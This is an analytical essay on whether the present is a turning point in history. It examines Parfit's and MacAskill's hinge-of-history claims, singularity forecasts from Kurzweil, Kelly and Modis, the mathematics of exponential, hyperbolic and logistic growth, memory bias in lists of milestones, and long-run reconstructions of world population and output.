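# Whether the present is a turning point in history or only looks like one from where we stand

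## What it would mean for the present to be special

Many writers think the present is a turning point, a time after which history runs differently. Their usual reason is the speed of technological change. Farming began about 10,000 years ago and the Industrial Revolution about 250 years ago, and much of what separates modern life from medieval life is more recent still. Sceptics reply that people would feel they were at a turning point at any time during a long period of technological progress, so the feeling is poor evidence that the present is special.

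The best-known version of the claim comes from the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit. He wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history", and in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) that "we live during the hinge of history". He argued that after two centuries of scientific discovery the world was changing faster than ever, and that people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings. If they acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk at Oxford, he said that if there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe, this may be the most critical part of the universe's history, because a galaxy-wide civilisation could start only from here.

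In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher MacAskill (2020) gathers these passages and observes that Parfit asserts the claim in his books without arguing for it. The talk does contain one argument, which is that asteroids and other dangers threaten a species living on a single planet, and that the danger will fall once people have settled others.

An older remark is linked to the mathematician John von Neumann. In the memoir *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology, which "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. (In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or has no defined value.) The sentence is Ulam's summary and leaves open which speaker said what, though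 later writers often print it as von Neumann's own words. Retellings also tend to drop "appearance", the word that matters most to the question of whether the present is special or only looks it. For example, *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) says that von Neumann forecast the singularity's arrival.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised the term "singularity" in 2005, predicting human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. Sam Altman (2025), the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". Fortune (2026) reported in July that comments by Altman and Elon Musk had brought the term fresh attention.

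### Speed, brevity and influence

Parfit's passage contains at least three claims: that change is faster now than before or after, that this fast period is short compared with what precedes and follows it, and that people now have unusual power over what comes next. Parfit compares the present speed of change only with the past, and leaves the reader to suppose that things will be calmer once the dangerous centuries are over.

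None of the three implies the others. Imagine an island with a 10,000-year history whose people invent something useful every year from year 1,000 to year 9,000, and hardly anything before or after. A woman born in year 5,000 lives in a fast period, but that period covers most of the island's history, and she has little influence because her neighbours will soon invent whatever she doesn't. Suppose instead that all the inventions come in a single century, long before she is born. The fast period is then brief, but she doesn't live in it. Or suppose that nobody ever invents anything, but in year 5,000 a council adopts an inheritance law that its descendants never manage to repeal. The council's members have enormous influence, even though the island never has a fast period.

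Some thinkers also separate the speed of change from its importance. The physicist Eric Chaisson, as Eden describes him, accepts that change is accelerating and even that superintelligence is coming, but sees no reason to rank that step above the earlier ones by which complex systems arose. Harris, in *Summary*, an outline of MacAskill's chapter, says that rapid change might even reduce influence, because plans for the very long term are hard to carry out when the surroundings keep changing unpredictably.

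MacAskill defines a time's influence as the expected good that a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at that time rather than investing it. Influence in this sense depends on knowledge, so a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future, but had no means of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time and had little influence. This definition is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word. Mogensen (2022) points out in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that it is surprising to hear that later people have more influence than earlier ones, because earlier people shaped the opportunities and values of everyone since. The claim stops being surprising only if much of what earlier people did for later ones counts as investment, and Mogensen thinks MacAskill never clearly distinguishes investment from direct spending. Using this definition, MacAskill concludes that people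 today are probably not among the most influential who will ever live.

### How long "the present" lasts

Parfit spoke of the next few centuries. MacAskill asks about people alive today because he wants to know whether altruists should spend their money now or save it. A decisive century that starts after their deaths would be a reason to save. Altman means something nearer to a decade. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, quotes the historian of technology Vaclav Smil, who considers the change of the past six generations the fastest and deepest in 5,000 years of recorded history.

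Whether the present is special can depend on how long a period "the present" covers. If it means the whole period since 1800, it is fairly easy to argue that change has been unusually fast compared with the millennia before, but that doesn't make the 2020s more special than the 1880s. If it means this decade, we need evidence that distinguishes the decade from the rest of the industrial era, and two centuries of growth can't provide that. MacAskill raises the same objection to claims that the present is unusually influential. It may matter a great deal that humanity is young, lives on one planet and is growing quickly, but all of this will plausibly be true for the next few centuries too.

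Brevity is also hard to establish, because a period is brief only if it ends. Bostrom compresses the history of the Earth into one year. On that scale, *Homo sapiens* appears less than 12 minutes before midnight on the last day, farming begins a little over a minute before midnight, the Industrial Revolution falls within the last 2 seconds, and the computer appears in the last 0.4 seconds. The comparison covers only the past, so it shows that the period of fast growth began recently, but not whether it will be short, which depends on future growth.

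### Three growth curves

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate r. A quantity that starts at y0 follows

y = y0 exp(rt)

and doubles every ln(2)/r years, which at 2% a year is about 35 years. The doubling time never changes.

In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises with size. In the simplest version the rate is proportional to y, so that dy/dt = ay², and the solution is

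y = C/(T − t), with C = 1/a.

In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half of the time left before a fixed date T. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit in before T, and the formula gives infinity at T. No physical quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbolic trend has to break before then. In 1960, Time reported that Heinz von Foerster had used a formula of this type to calculate that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, though the magazine added that he did not really believe it.

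Logistic growth, the S-curve, starts out almost exponential and levels off at a ceiling L:

y = L/(1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

The table compares the three, each starting from 1. The exponential column doubles every 10 years, the hyperbolic column becomes infinite in year 100, and the logistic column at first grows at nearly the same rate as the exponential one but levels off at 33.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic | Logistic gain over previous 20 years |
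|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 20 | 4 | 1.25 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 16 | 1.7 | 11 | 7.3 |
| 60 | 64 | 2.5 | 22 | 11 |
| 80 | 256 | 5 | 29.3 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 1,024 | infinite | 32 | 2.7 |

In year 20, someone with only the figures to date would struggle to tell the logistic column from the exponential one. The hyperbolic column looks the least remarkable of the three for most of the century.

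The gains in the last column rise and then fall because logistic growth obeys dy/dt = ky(1 − y/L). As the quantity grows, the factor y increases while the factor (1 − y/L), the share of the ceiling still unused, shrinks. Their product is zero at y = 0 and y = L and symmetrical in between, so it peaks at y = L/2. The quantity reaches that level at t = t0, which is year 50 in the table, when it is growing by kL/4 per year. Percentage growth, however, falls throughout, from about 6.7% a year at the start of the table to about 3.5% at the midpoint. A person living at the midpoint would therefore see the largest yearly gains in history even though the growth rate had nearly halved.

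This midpoint is the logistic curve's inflection point, where its bend changes direction. Yearly gains peak there and shrink afterward. In everyday use the phrase means nearly the opposite, and a chief executive who announces that an industry has reached an inflection point means that things are about to speed up. The other two curves have no inflection point, since they bend upward everywhere.

A plateau is a lasting period in which a technology, or technology as a whole, improves little or not at all. It may come before the limits of what is possible, because people stop trying, run out of money, or find the next step too hard. Technological maturity is the special case in which nearly every capability that is physically possible and practicable has been attained. Bostrom conjectures that humanity will reach something like it unless research and development effectively cease, whatever order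 the inventions come in. A plateau in one technology does not imply a plateau in all of them. According to Kurzweil, as summarised in *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), single technologies follow S-curves and level off, but each new curve is steeper than the last, so technology as a whole keeps improving exponentially.

### How the observer's date could create the impression

A perspective artefact is a feature of how history looks from the observer's date, not of history itself. Three possible artefacts cast doubt on different claims.

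One reason the present can look like a turning point is that some curves look the same from every date. On an exponential curve, the level at any past date divided by the level today depends only on how long ago that date was. A chart that ends in 1900 and a chart that ends in 2000, each scaled to fit its page, therefore have the same shape, with a long flat stretch and a steep finish. In absolute terms, every generation on such a curve is right to say that the world has never changed as fast. Altman makes this point in the same essay in which he announces the takeoff, writing that the curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". The historian Henry Adams had the same impression more than a century earlier. According to Fisher and Severini, he proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 after studying how fast coal output doubled, and by 1909 he expected progress to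 resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

But this explanation works only if the curve was exponential. On a hyperbolic curve the percentage growth rate rises, from 1% a year at the start of the table to 5% in year 80, so a late observer who says growth is faster than it was for her ancestors is right. People also did not have the impression at every date. Bostrom relays the economist Robert Heilbroner's thesis that, until about 1700, almost everyone expected the material world to stay as it was. Technology had changed too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime. The sceptic's reply can therefore apply only to observers on the visible part of a rise, who are a much smaller group than all observers.

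The historical record could also create a false impression that change has sped up. Recent events leave documents, machines and witnesses, while most old ones leave nothing. Even if people have always invented at a steady pace, a list of important inventions will cluster near the date it was compiled, because only the biggest early inventions survive in the record. The fast period would also seem short, because it would always appear to have begun recently.

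The remaining candidate is a bias in how people rank themselves among everyone who has lived or will live. It mostly affects claims about influence. MacAskill attributes the bias to salience. People see the importance of what happens around them, take the past for granted and cannot picture the institutions of the future. His example is Li Si, who in the third century BC urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states because, he said, this was the one moment in 10,000 ages. The example is slightly awkward because Qin did unify China and the unification mattered for a very long time, but Li Si still seems to have exaggerated in ranking that moment above all others. MacAskill suspects a second bias in people like himself and Parfit, who want the world to do more about extinction risk and so have a motive to find the present decisive. Von Neumann may be another case. Ulam recalls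 that von Neumann guessed the course of the Second World War amazingly well, then thought a new calamity extremely likely almost as soon as the war had ended.

An impression can come from one of these sources and still be true. But if people would believe their time was special whether or not it was, their belief is no evidence either way, and the claims about speed, brevity and influence each need other support.

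## Why growth curves and lists of milestones seem to turn upward at the present

People who think history is at a turning point often show one of two pictures. One is a curve of some quantity, such as computing power, that stays nearly flat for most of its length, then rises steeply at the right-hand edge. The other is a list of great events, such as the first cities, the printing press and the Internet, whose dates get closer together towards the present. Both pictures can look like this even if nothing about the present is unusual, but the causes differ, and so do the ways to check for them.

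### Exponential curves have no knee

In 2006 the technology writer Kevin Kelly published an essay called *The Singularity Is Always Near* on his blog, The Technium. He posted it again on Substack in early 2026, where it drew a new round of comments. His target was Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kelly argues that if something grows exponentially, the date at which it seems to shoot up to infinity will always be "just about now". If Benjamin Franklin had drawn such a chart in 1800, he would have found the singularity in 1800, and people who draw one in 3006 will find it just ahead of them. (Franklin died in 1790, but nothing hangs on that.)

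Suppose a quantity grows at 2% a year, doubling about every 35 years, and its level in 2000 is 100. The table shows the view from three dates.

| Seen from | Level | Added in the last 35 years | Added in all earlier time | Added in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 13.8 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0.3 |
| 2000 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 2 |
| 2100 | 725 | 362 | 362 | 14 |

If the total of human achievement doubles every 35 years, then at any date half of it has come within the previous 35 years. In that case, people in 1900 could truthfully say that the world had grown as much in their own adult lives as in all earlier history, and people in 2000 and 2100 could say the same.

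Kurzweil calls the stage at which an exponential starts to look explosive its "knee", and he thinks that we are near it. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book, replies that an exponential has no such place. He draws one exponential four times with different vertical scales, and the apparent knee slides from time 70 to time 7. The reason is a piece of algebra. Multiplying an exponential by a constant c has the same effect as moving it sideways:

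c exp(rt) = exp(r(t + ln(c)/r))

If we stretch the 2% curve vertically by a factor of two, the knee moves 35 years earlier and nothing else changes, so the knee's position depends on the vertical scale we choose for the graph.

Philip Winston made the same point with a set of charts that Kelly added to his essay. In the first, the curve of progress seems to turn vertical in 30 years' time. Winston then extends the same curve by ten years and rescales the chart to fit. The part that had looked vertical now lies flat along the bottom, and a new vertical stretch appears at the new edge. Extending the curve again has the same result. The last chart uses a logarithmic axis, where each equal step stands for the same multiplication, and the curve becomes a straight line. The effect is this strong only when growth is fast. If a quantity doubles every year, ten more years push the old endpoint down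 to about a thousandth of the chart's height, but at 2% a year it still stands at 82%.

So the bend is no evidence that the present is special, though the amount of change per year has grown. The last column of the table rises from 0.3 to 14. If what matters is the absolute amount, such as the number of new machines people have to get used to each year, then people in 2000 did face about seven times as much change as people in 1900. They would have been wrong only to infer that their grandchildren would not face a similar increase on a larger scale.

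Kelly's argument also requires the growth to be exponential, as he says himself. A hyperbolic curve does single out a date, and an observer partway along the curve can find it by plotting one divided by the quantity. For the hyperbolic column in the earlier table of three growth curves, this gives 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in years 0, 20, 40 and 60. These numbers fall in a straight line that reaches zero in year 100, and an observer who extends the line gets that same date in year 40 or year 80. For the exponential column, the same calculation gives 1, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.02, which never reaches zero. We can therefore use data to settle whether a growth record points to a date, and for the world economy the relevant data are the long-run records of output.

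Henry Adams, with his "Law of Acceleration" of 1904, actually did what Kelly imagines Franklin doing. According to Fisher and Severini, he later extended the law from coal to "Thought", which he believed progressed as regularly as a body in motion. His mistake was to infer the date of a coming climax from steady growth, since growth with a constant doubling time doesn't single out any year. But in 1909 the latest date he gave, 2025, was still 116 years off, so he can't simply have mistaken the end of his chart for the climax.

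### What Kurzweil kept of the argument

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) conceded that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is not a discrete event. He wrote that the idea had never been about infinity. His metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can't easily see, and densities there are large but finite.

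He still claimed that smooth growth has explosive effects once it reaches a high enough level. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, went from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, 40,000 and then 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network went from 10 million nodes to 20, 40 and then 80 million. The curve has the same shape in both periods, but the growth in the second transformed far more of the world.

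I think this is right, but the later doublings stand out because of the number of people there are to connect, which is a fact from outside the curve. Exponential growth without such a threshold can be very dull. A post on the blog of CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton, gives the example of a savings account at 1% interest, which grows exponentially and never makes its owner suddenly rich. Kurzweil's own threshold is the computing power needed to simulate a human brain, which he puts at between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second, using the higher figure to be cautious. Whether anything happens when cheap computers pass that number depends on brains and software, so we can't learn it from a chart of hardware prices.

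A reader who commented on the 2026 repost raised a related objection. Kelly had shown that no point on an exponential is special as a rate, the reader wrote, but phase transitions are not about rates. (Water that cools smoothly still freezes all at once.) Kelly conceded this. He said he had conflated the intelligence explosion with the abrupt change of state it might lead to, and that such a change could come "any day now". He had already argued in his original essay that people inside a great transition cannot perceive it, and that the path to language, for example, must have seemed continuous to everyone on it. If so, the shape of a growth curve is not evidence for or against a turning point.

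### The Countdown to Singularity chart

Kurzweil's book also has a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", on which each point is a great event, such as the origin of life or the invention of writing. The horizontal axis shows how many years before the present the event happened, with the oldest on the left. The vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step is a factor of ten. The points fall almost on a straight line from the top left, where the gaps last billions of years, to the bottom right, where they last decades.

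This chart and several like it use data from Modis, who merged lists from thirteen sources into 28 "canonical" milestones, most of them averages over a cluster of events. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) reprints the dates, counted back from the year 2000. The last two columns below are calculated from these dates by subtraction and division.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Gap divided by age |
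|---|---|---|---|
| Life on Earth | 4.0 billion | 1.9 billion | 0.48 |
| Multicellular life | 1.0 billion | 570 million | 0.57 |
| Stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 0.75 |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 0.50 |
| Greek democracy, Buddha | 2,437 | 997 | 0.41 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 316 | 0.59 |
| Industrial Revolution | 223 | 123 | 0.55 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
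| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |

The line is straight because the gap between one milestone and the next is usually around half of the first one's age, whether that age is four billion years or a hundred.

The shrinking gaps between milestones are less remarkable than they look on a chart that plots the gap after each milestone against the milestone's age. The next milestone on the list is also in the past, so the gap can't be longer than the age, and every point must fall below the chart's diagonal. The endpoints determine most of the rest of the pattern. Modis's list runs from the Big Bang, 15.5 billion years ago, to 5 years ago in 27 steps, so each milestone must be, on average, about 45% as old as the one before it. Any other list of 28 events with the same endpoints would have the same average, even if the events in between were chosen at random. Only the evenness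 of the steps depends on history, or on the choices of the person who compiles the list.

Another problem is that the horizontal axis cannot show the future. Each step to the right divides the time before the present by ten, from 100 years to 10 years, then to one year, then to about five weeks, so the axis never reaches the present. If the gap between each milestone and the next is always half the milestone's age, the gap shrinks to zero only as the age does, and age is always measured back from the observer's own date.

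We can check Kelly's claim about Franklin by counting back from 1800 on Modis's dates and dropping everything later. Each age shrinks by 200 years, which doesn't visibly move the apes or the first cities on the graph. The gap divided by the age becomes 0.52 for writing, 0.45 for Greek democracy and 0.93 for the Renaissance. On an axis that spans ten powers of ten, doubling or halving a value moves it less than a third of the way from one power to the next. Franklin would have seen much the same line, running towards 1800.

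Kevin Drum, who wrote for the Washington Monthly, noticed that the line on Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the present, and he extended it. The extended line leads to the absurd conclusion that a major event a year ago should have been followed by another six months later, and one a month ago by another within about two weeks. There should have been infinitely many such events by now, so Drum's version of the chart puts the singularity at the present day.

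Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid". He said that one may extend a straight line only if time is on a linear axis and the other quantity is on a logarithmic one, and only if the technologies behind the trend have room to continue. The chart, he said, was meant only to show that there had been acceleration. He is right about the axes, but this means that the chart gives no date, even though it is called "Countdown". The milestones also don't form a straight line on the axes he allows. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) plots them with linear time and a logarithmic rate of events, and the resulting curve turns sharply upward near the end.

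Kelly slips here as well. He treats the straight line as a sign of exponential growth and concludes that the rate is the same everywhere along it. On Kurzweil's axes a straight line of this slope means that the rate of events is hyperbolic. Bellina and colleagues fit Modis's milestones with

events per year = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. For another list, of 20 biological and social turning points that Alexander Panov compiled, they get 2027 in place of 2029. The argument about exponential curves therefore does not dispose of the milestones. If they are reliable data, they really do single out a date. The doubt has to be about the list.

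### How forgetting can produce acceleration

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built a neater series than Modis's and then gave the best reason to distrust it. He measures time in 80-year lifetimes before 2040, which he calls Omega, after Teilhard de Chardin's 1916 term. Each step in the series halves the time left until Omega.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Approximate date | Developments |
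|---|---|---|
| 512 | 39,000 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,000 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8,000 BC | Agriculture, permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3,000 BC | Writing, first high civilisations |
| 32 | 500 BC | Greek science and democracy |
| 16 | 760 | Printing in China, Islamic science |
| 8 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, Renaissance, Reformation |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, first steam engines |
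| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, electricity, germ theory |
| 1 | 1960 | Computers, spacecraft, population explosion |
| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers, World Wide Web |

Schmidhuber says the dates fit to within not much more than 10%. But the entries are broad. The one for 1400 covers some three centuries, from the Mongol Empire to the start of the Scientific Revolution, and with so much to choose from, it would be hard not to find something important near any date. He found a similar series in the history of computing, from the first mechanical calculator in 1623 through Babbage in the 1830s and Gödel, Turing and Zuse in the 1930s to the World Wide Web in 1990. This led him to expect the next radical change by 2015. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), which has a later version of the long series, he adds an entry for 2020, by which time many computers would have more raw power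 than a brain, and asks whether programs that rewrite themselves will have started a runaway improvement by about 2030.

He then tells the reader to be skeptical of the list. He was born in 1963, would very much like to see Omega, and probably can't expect to live long past 2040, so he has a motive to find patterns that converge within his lifetime. He adds that a historian in 1525 could have found a similar pattern. Western printing began around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation followed 24 years after that. If we keep halving the intervals, they add up to 96 years, which puts the point of convergence in 1540.

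Schmidhuber proposes that people, and perhaps whole societies in their history books, give equal amounts of memory to stretches of the past that double in length the further back they go. For example, the last 80 years get one chapter, and the 160 years before that get another of the same length. If so, important events will always seem to come faster and faster, which may be why there has "never been a shortage of prophets" who think the end is near.

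Suppose that exactly one notable event happens every year, forever, so there is no acceleration, and that a list includes only the events people remember. Suppose the probability of remembering an event more than ten years old is inversely proportional to its age, for instance 10 divided by its age in years. The expected number of remembered events between age a and age 2a is then the integral of 10/x from a to 2a, which is 10 ln(2), or about 7, for any a of at least 10.

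| Years before the list | Events that happened | Events people remember |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 10 | 7 |
| 20 to 40 | 20 | 7 |
| 80 to 160 | 80 | 7 |
| 640 to 1,280 | 640 | 7 |
| 5,120 to 10,240 | 5,120 | 7 |

Anyone who reads this list will see history speed up. A thousand years back, great events come about once a century. A hundred years back they come once a decade, and ten years back they come every year. For a list drawn up in year Y, the rate is

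events per year = 10/(Y − t)

which has the same form as the curve that Bellina and colleagues fitted, with the date of the list where they have 2029. A scholar who writes such a list in 1500 will find that history converges on 1500. Modis's 28 milestones are a sparser version of the same pattern, with a little under one per doubling of age all the way back to the Big Bang.

Selective interest can have the same effect as forgetting, which can't explain the older part of his list because nobody ever remembered the first flowering plants. The list follows the branch of life that leads to us and becomes more detailed as it gets closer. It includes the first orangutans, 16.6 million years ago, and the split between humans and chimpanzees, but no event in the history of beetles. A list of the steps that led to another living species would also become more detailed towards the present, with different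 steps.

### Does the acceleration survive testing?

Schmidhuber objects to the usual defence of the milestones, that many independent authorities agree on them, because Kurzweil's historians are all our contemporaries and so presumably share a bias. Adding more lists by contemporaries would not correct it. The lists were also not compiled independently. In his review of Kurzweil's book, Modis says that he used fourteen sets of milestones, that one came without dates, which he supplied, and that another consisted of his own guesses, heavily influenced by the other twelve. Only one set, from Carl Sagan, covered the whole range with dates. Kurzweil then added Modis's average of thirteen of the sets as a further set, and claimed fifteen independent sources.

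A standard way to test a trend is to hide the latest data and see whether the forecast changes. Bellina and colleagues give an example from world population. With data up to 800, Charlemagne would have projected a singularity 300 years ahead, and Napoleon, a thousand years later, would have projected one only 30 years ahead. A predicted date that moves later as the observer does looks like an artefact of perspective. But the example comes from *Doomsday* (1960), by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, which put the singularity at 13 November 2026, and there the 300 and 30 years may have been margins of error around 2026. If so, the example supports the opposite conclusion, because Charlemagne and Napoleon would both have projected a singularity in our century, Charlemagne with the wider margin of error.

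Cutting off the data is a poor test for milestones in any case. Suppose that someone in 2000 draws up a list under the 1/age rule, and we delete everything after 1500. The remaining events still thin out with their distance from 2000, because that is when the compiler lived, so the shortened list still appears to accelerate towards 2000. Real acceleration towards 2000 would give the same result. We need lists that people actually drew up in earlier centuries, but Schmidhuber's historian of 1525 is hypothetical.

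The fitted date gives a weaker check. If forgetting explains all of the apparent acceleration, the date should match the year the list was compiled, so a clearly later date would be evidence for real acceleration. Bellina and colleagues get 2029 from milestones that Modis published in 2002, but that date may be too late. Modis counts his dates back from 2000, while their appendix gives almost the same numbers as years before 2020, which would put the Internet milestone in 2015. If they used those labels in the fit, correcting them moves the date to about 2009, only a few years after Modis drew up the list. They also say that the statistical error makes a reliable date almost impossible to obtain.

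In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) allows that fading memory "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern" of his milestones. He reprints a passage that he got into a 2012 book over the editor's vehement objections. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged among the milestones because it was as important as the Internet. Modis asks whether Thomas Edison would have thought so, and whether people in a thousand years will know what Facebook was.

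He now thinks the problem is limited, for two reasons. First, the most important events should be remembered however old they are, so a short list of them is less prone to the problem than a long one. He therefore compares 128 milestones since the domestication of fire with the 56 that his sources mention at least twice, and the results barely differ. The next milestone after AI falls in 2052 on the long list and in 2050 on the short one. Second, the six most recent milestones, from the Renaissance onwards, largely determine his curve, and people are unlikely to have forgotten a major milestone from such a short period.

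I don't find the comparison of the two lists reassuring. The short list is a subset of the long one, and how often people mention an event measures how well they remember it. One of the sources is a set of 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which Modis checked and edited, and a language model is trained on the same history books that people learn from. The method also adds its own bias. Modis sorts the events into time bins that get geometrically wider towards the past, and for the short list he then averages the dates within each bin. This tends to produce milestones that get closer together towards the present, whatever the events are.

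The point about the last five or six centuries is stronger, since we surely haven't forgotten an invention from that period as important as the printing press. But people can also shorten the list of past milestones by grouping several events into one. Modis's Renaissance milestone includes the printing press, the discovery of the New World and the scientific method. Nuclear energy and the transistor together count as one milestone, the Internet as another and AI as a third, although they all fall within about 75 years. A historian in 2500 might well group all of these as one milestone, and the latest burst of acceleration would then disappear even though nothing had been forgotten.

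Forecasts from the milestones have not done well so far. If the gaps had kept shrinking at the old rate, five more milestones should have come in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, followed by infinitely many more by about 2022. In the 2024 paper Modis reports that he saw none, which he takes as evidence that change has passed its peak. The forgetting hypothesis predicts the same failure, because it holds that events crowd together only in the past of whoever makes the list. Modis has since decided that the emergence of AI in 2023 was a milestone comparable to the Internet. It came 14 years later than the accelerating trend implied and ten years earlier than his own S-curve implied. The result depends so much on one person's judgement of what counts as a milestone that I would not put much weight on it either way.

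The S-curve is suspicious too, because its peak has moved with the present. Modis's original study put the peak of change at the Internet, then the last milestone on the list. With AI added, the peak has moved forward to just before AI. A slowdown that is always forecast to start now deserves as much suspicion as a singularity that is always forecast to be near. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, discussing other forecasts, points out that exponentials do eventually turn into S-curves, but not necessarily at the moment when someone analyses them.

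Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, though. We may have lost most of the inventions of 20,000 BC, but we haven't lost an industrial revolution, because mines, furnaces and cities leave remains. It is also plausible that invention speeds up, because new things are largely combinations of old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts allow 1,023 combinations, and twenty allow more than a million. Bellina and colleagues show that a model based on this idea can produce the hyperbolic pattern in the milestones, but only if time is continuous. If the model moves in discrete steps, growth is explosive but never becomes infinite on any date.

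Officials recorded United States patents at the time, so the count does not depend on what later historians found memorable, although a patent for a trivial gadget counts as much as one for the telephone. The number of patents grew very quickly until about 1860 and has grown roughly exponentially since. The yearly additions have become much larger, as they do on any exponential curve, but the trend does not converge on a date.

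## What long-run records of population and output show

A record of world population or world output (the value at constant prices of everything people produce in a year) can include a figure for any year, whether or not anything memorable happened in it. Unlike in a list of milestones, forgotten events don't leave gaps in the early part, and nobody has to judge which years are important enough to include. But nobody measured either quantity for the whole world until modern times, so the early figures are reconstructions, and the case for a very long acceleration depends on their accuracy.

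### How historians reconstruct the early figures

Many economists take their early population figures from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. Researchers base estimates of this kind on the few ancient censuses, such as those of Rome and China, and fill the gaps by working out how many people a given type of farming can feed per square kilometre. McEvedy and Jones wrote in defence of their method that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often," a passage quoted in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

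Published population totals for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) points out that this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because authors copied and adjusted one another's numbers. For dates before 10,000 BC, the figures are little more than a guessed density multiplied by a guessed area. In 1984 one author arrived at half a million people this way, but his own density and area give 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, he readily assumed that his paper contained an error.

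Output is even harder to estimate than population. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated income per head for AD 1, 1000, 1500 and several later dates. For 10,000 BC, Roodman assumes bare subsistence, which Maddison put at $400 a year in 1990 prices, and multiplies it by 4 million people to get a world output of $1.6 billion. Between Maddison's dates before 1500, Roodman assumes that income per head rises and falls with population. This assumption is probably wrong for the Black Death, when incomes in Europe seem to have risen because there were fewer people, while Roodman's figure for world income per head falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400. Before 1500, the output series is essentially the population series multiplied by a number that hardly changes, so it adds little independent evidence.

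Roodman takes his margins of error from a database that climate modellers use. They are 100% for 10,000 BC, 75% for AD 1, 25% for 1700, 5% for 1900 and 1% for 2000.

### Growth before and after 1800

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) compiles a population series that goes back a million years and relies on McEvedy and Jones from 10,000 BC onwards. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) reprints much of it. The growth rates and doubling times below are calculated from the rounded totals.

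| Period | World population (millions) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 to 5 | 0.004% | 15,500 years |
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 to 50 | 0.06% | 1,200 years |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% | 570 years |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% | 730 years |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21% | 330 years |
| 1750–1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 0.51% | 140 years |
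| 1850–1950 | 1,200 to 2,500 | 0.73% | 94 years |
| 1950–2000 | 2,500 to 6,000 | 1.75% | 40 years |

The break is sharper in output than in population, because after 1800 people became richer as well as more numerous. By Roodman's figures, world output grew from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $741 billion in 1820, an average of 0.05% a year, or one doubling every 1,300 years. It then grew by an average of 2.3% a year, or one doubling every 30 years, to reach $73.6 trillion in 2019.

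The table also shows that population grew more slowly in the first millennium AD than in any of the four millennia before it, although there were several times as many people as in 1000 BC. People who think that growth rises with the size of the population have to attribute this slowdown to bad luck.

### Why more people could mean faster growth

Kremer had a theory that explains why growth might rise with size, and it needs only two assumptions. The first is that a larger population produces more inventions, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. The second comes from Thomas Malthus. Until recently, better technology led to more people and not to richer ones, so population rose in step with technology. If technology improves at a rate proportional to population P, and population keeps pace with technology, then

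(dP/dt)/P = gP

where g is a constant. This is the simplest form of hyperbolic growth.

To test the theory, Kremer compared the growth rate in each interval with the size of the population. If the growth rate is proportional to population raised to the power B, then B is 0 under steady exponential growth and 1 under his theory. According to Roodman, Kremer estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, using data up to 1960. Kremer also compared societies that could not learn technology from one another, and found that those with larger initial populations later had faster technological change and population growth. This second test doesn't depend on the exact shape of the world population curve, though it still requires estimates of early populations.

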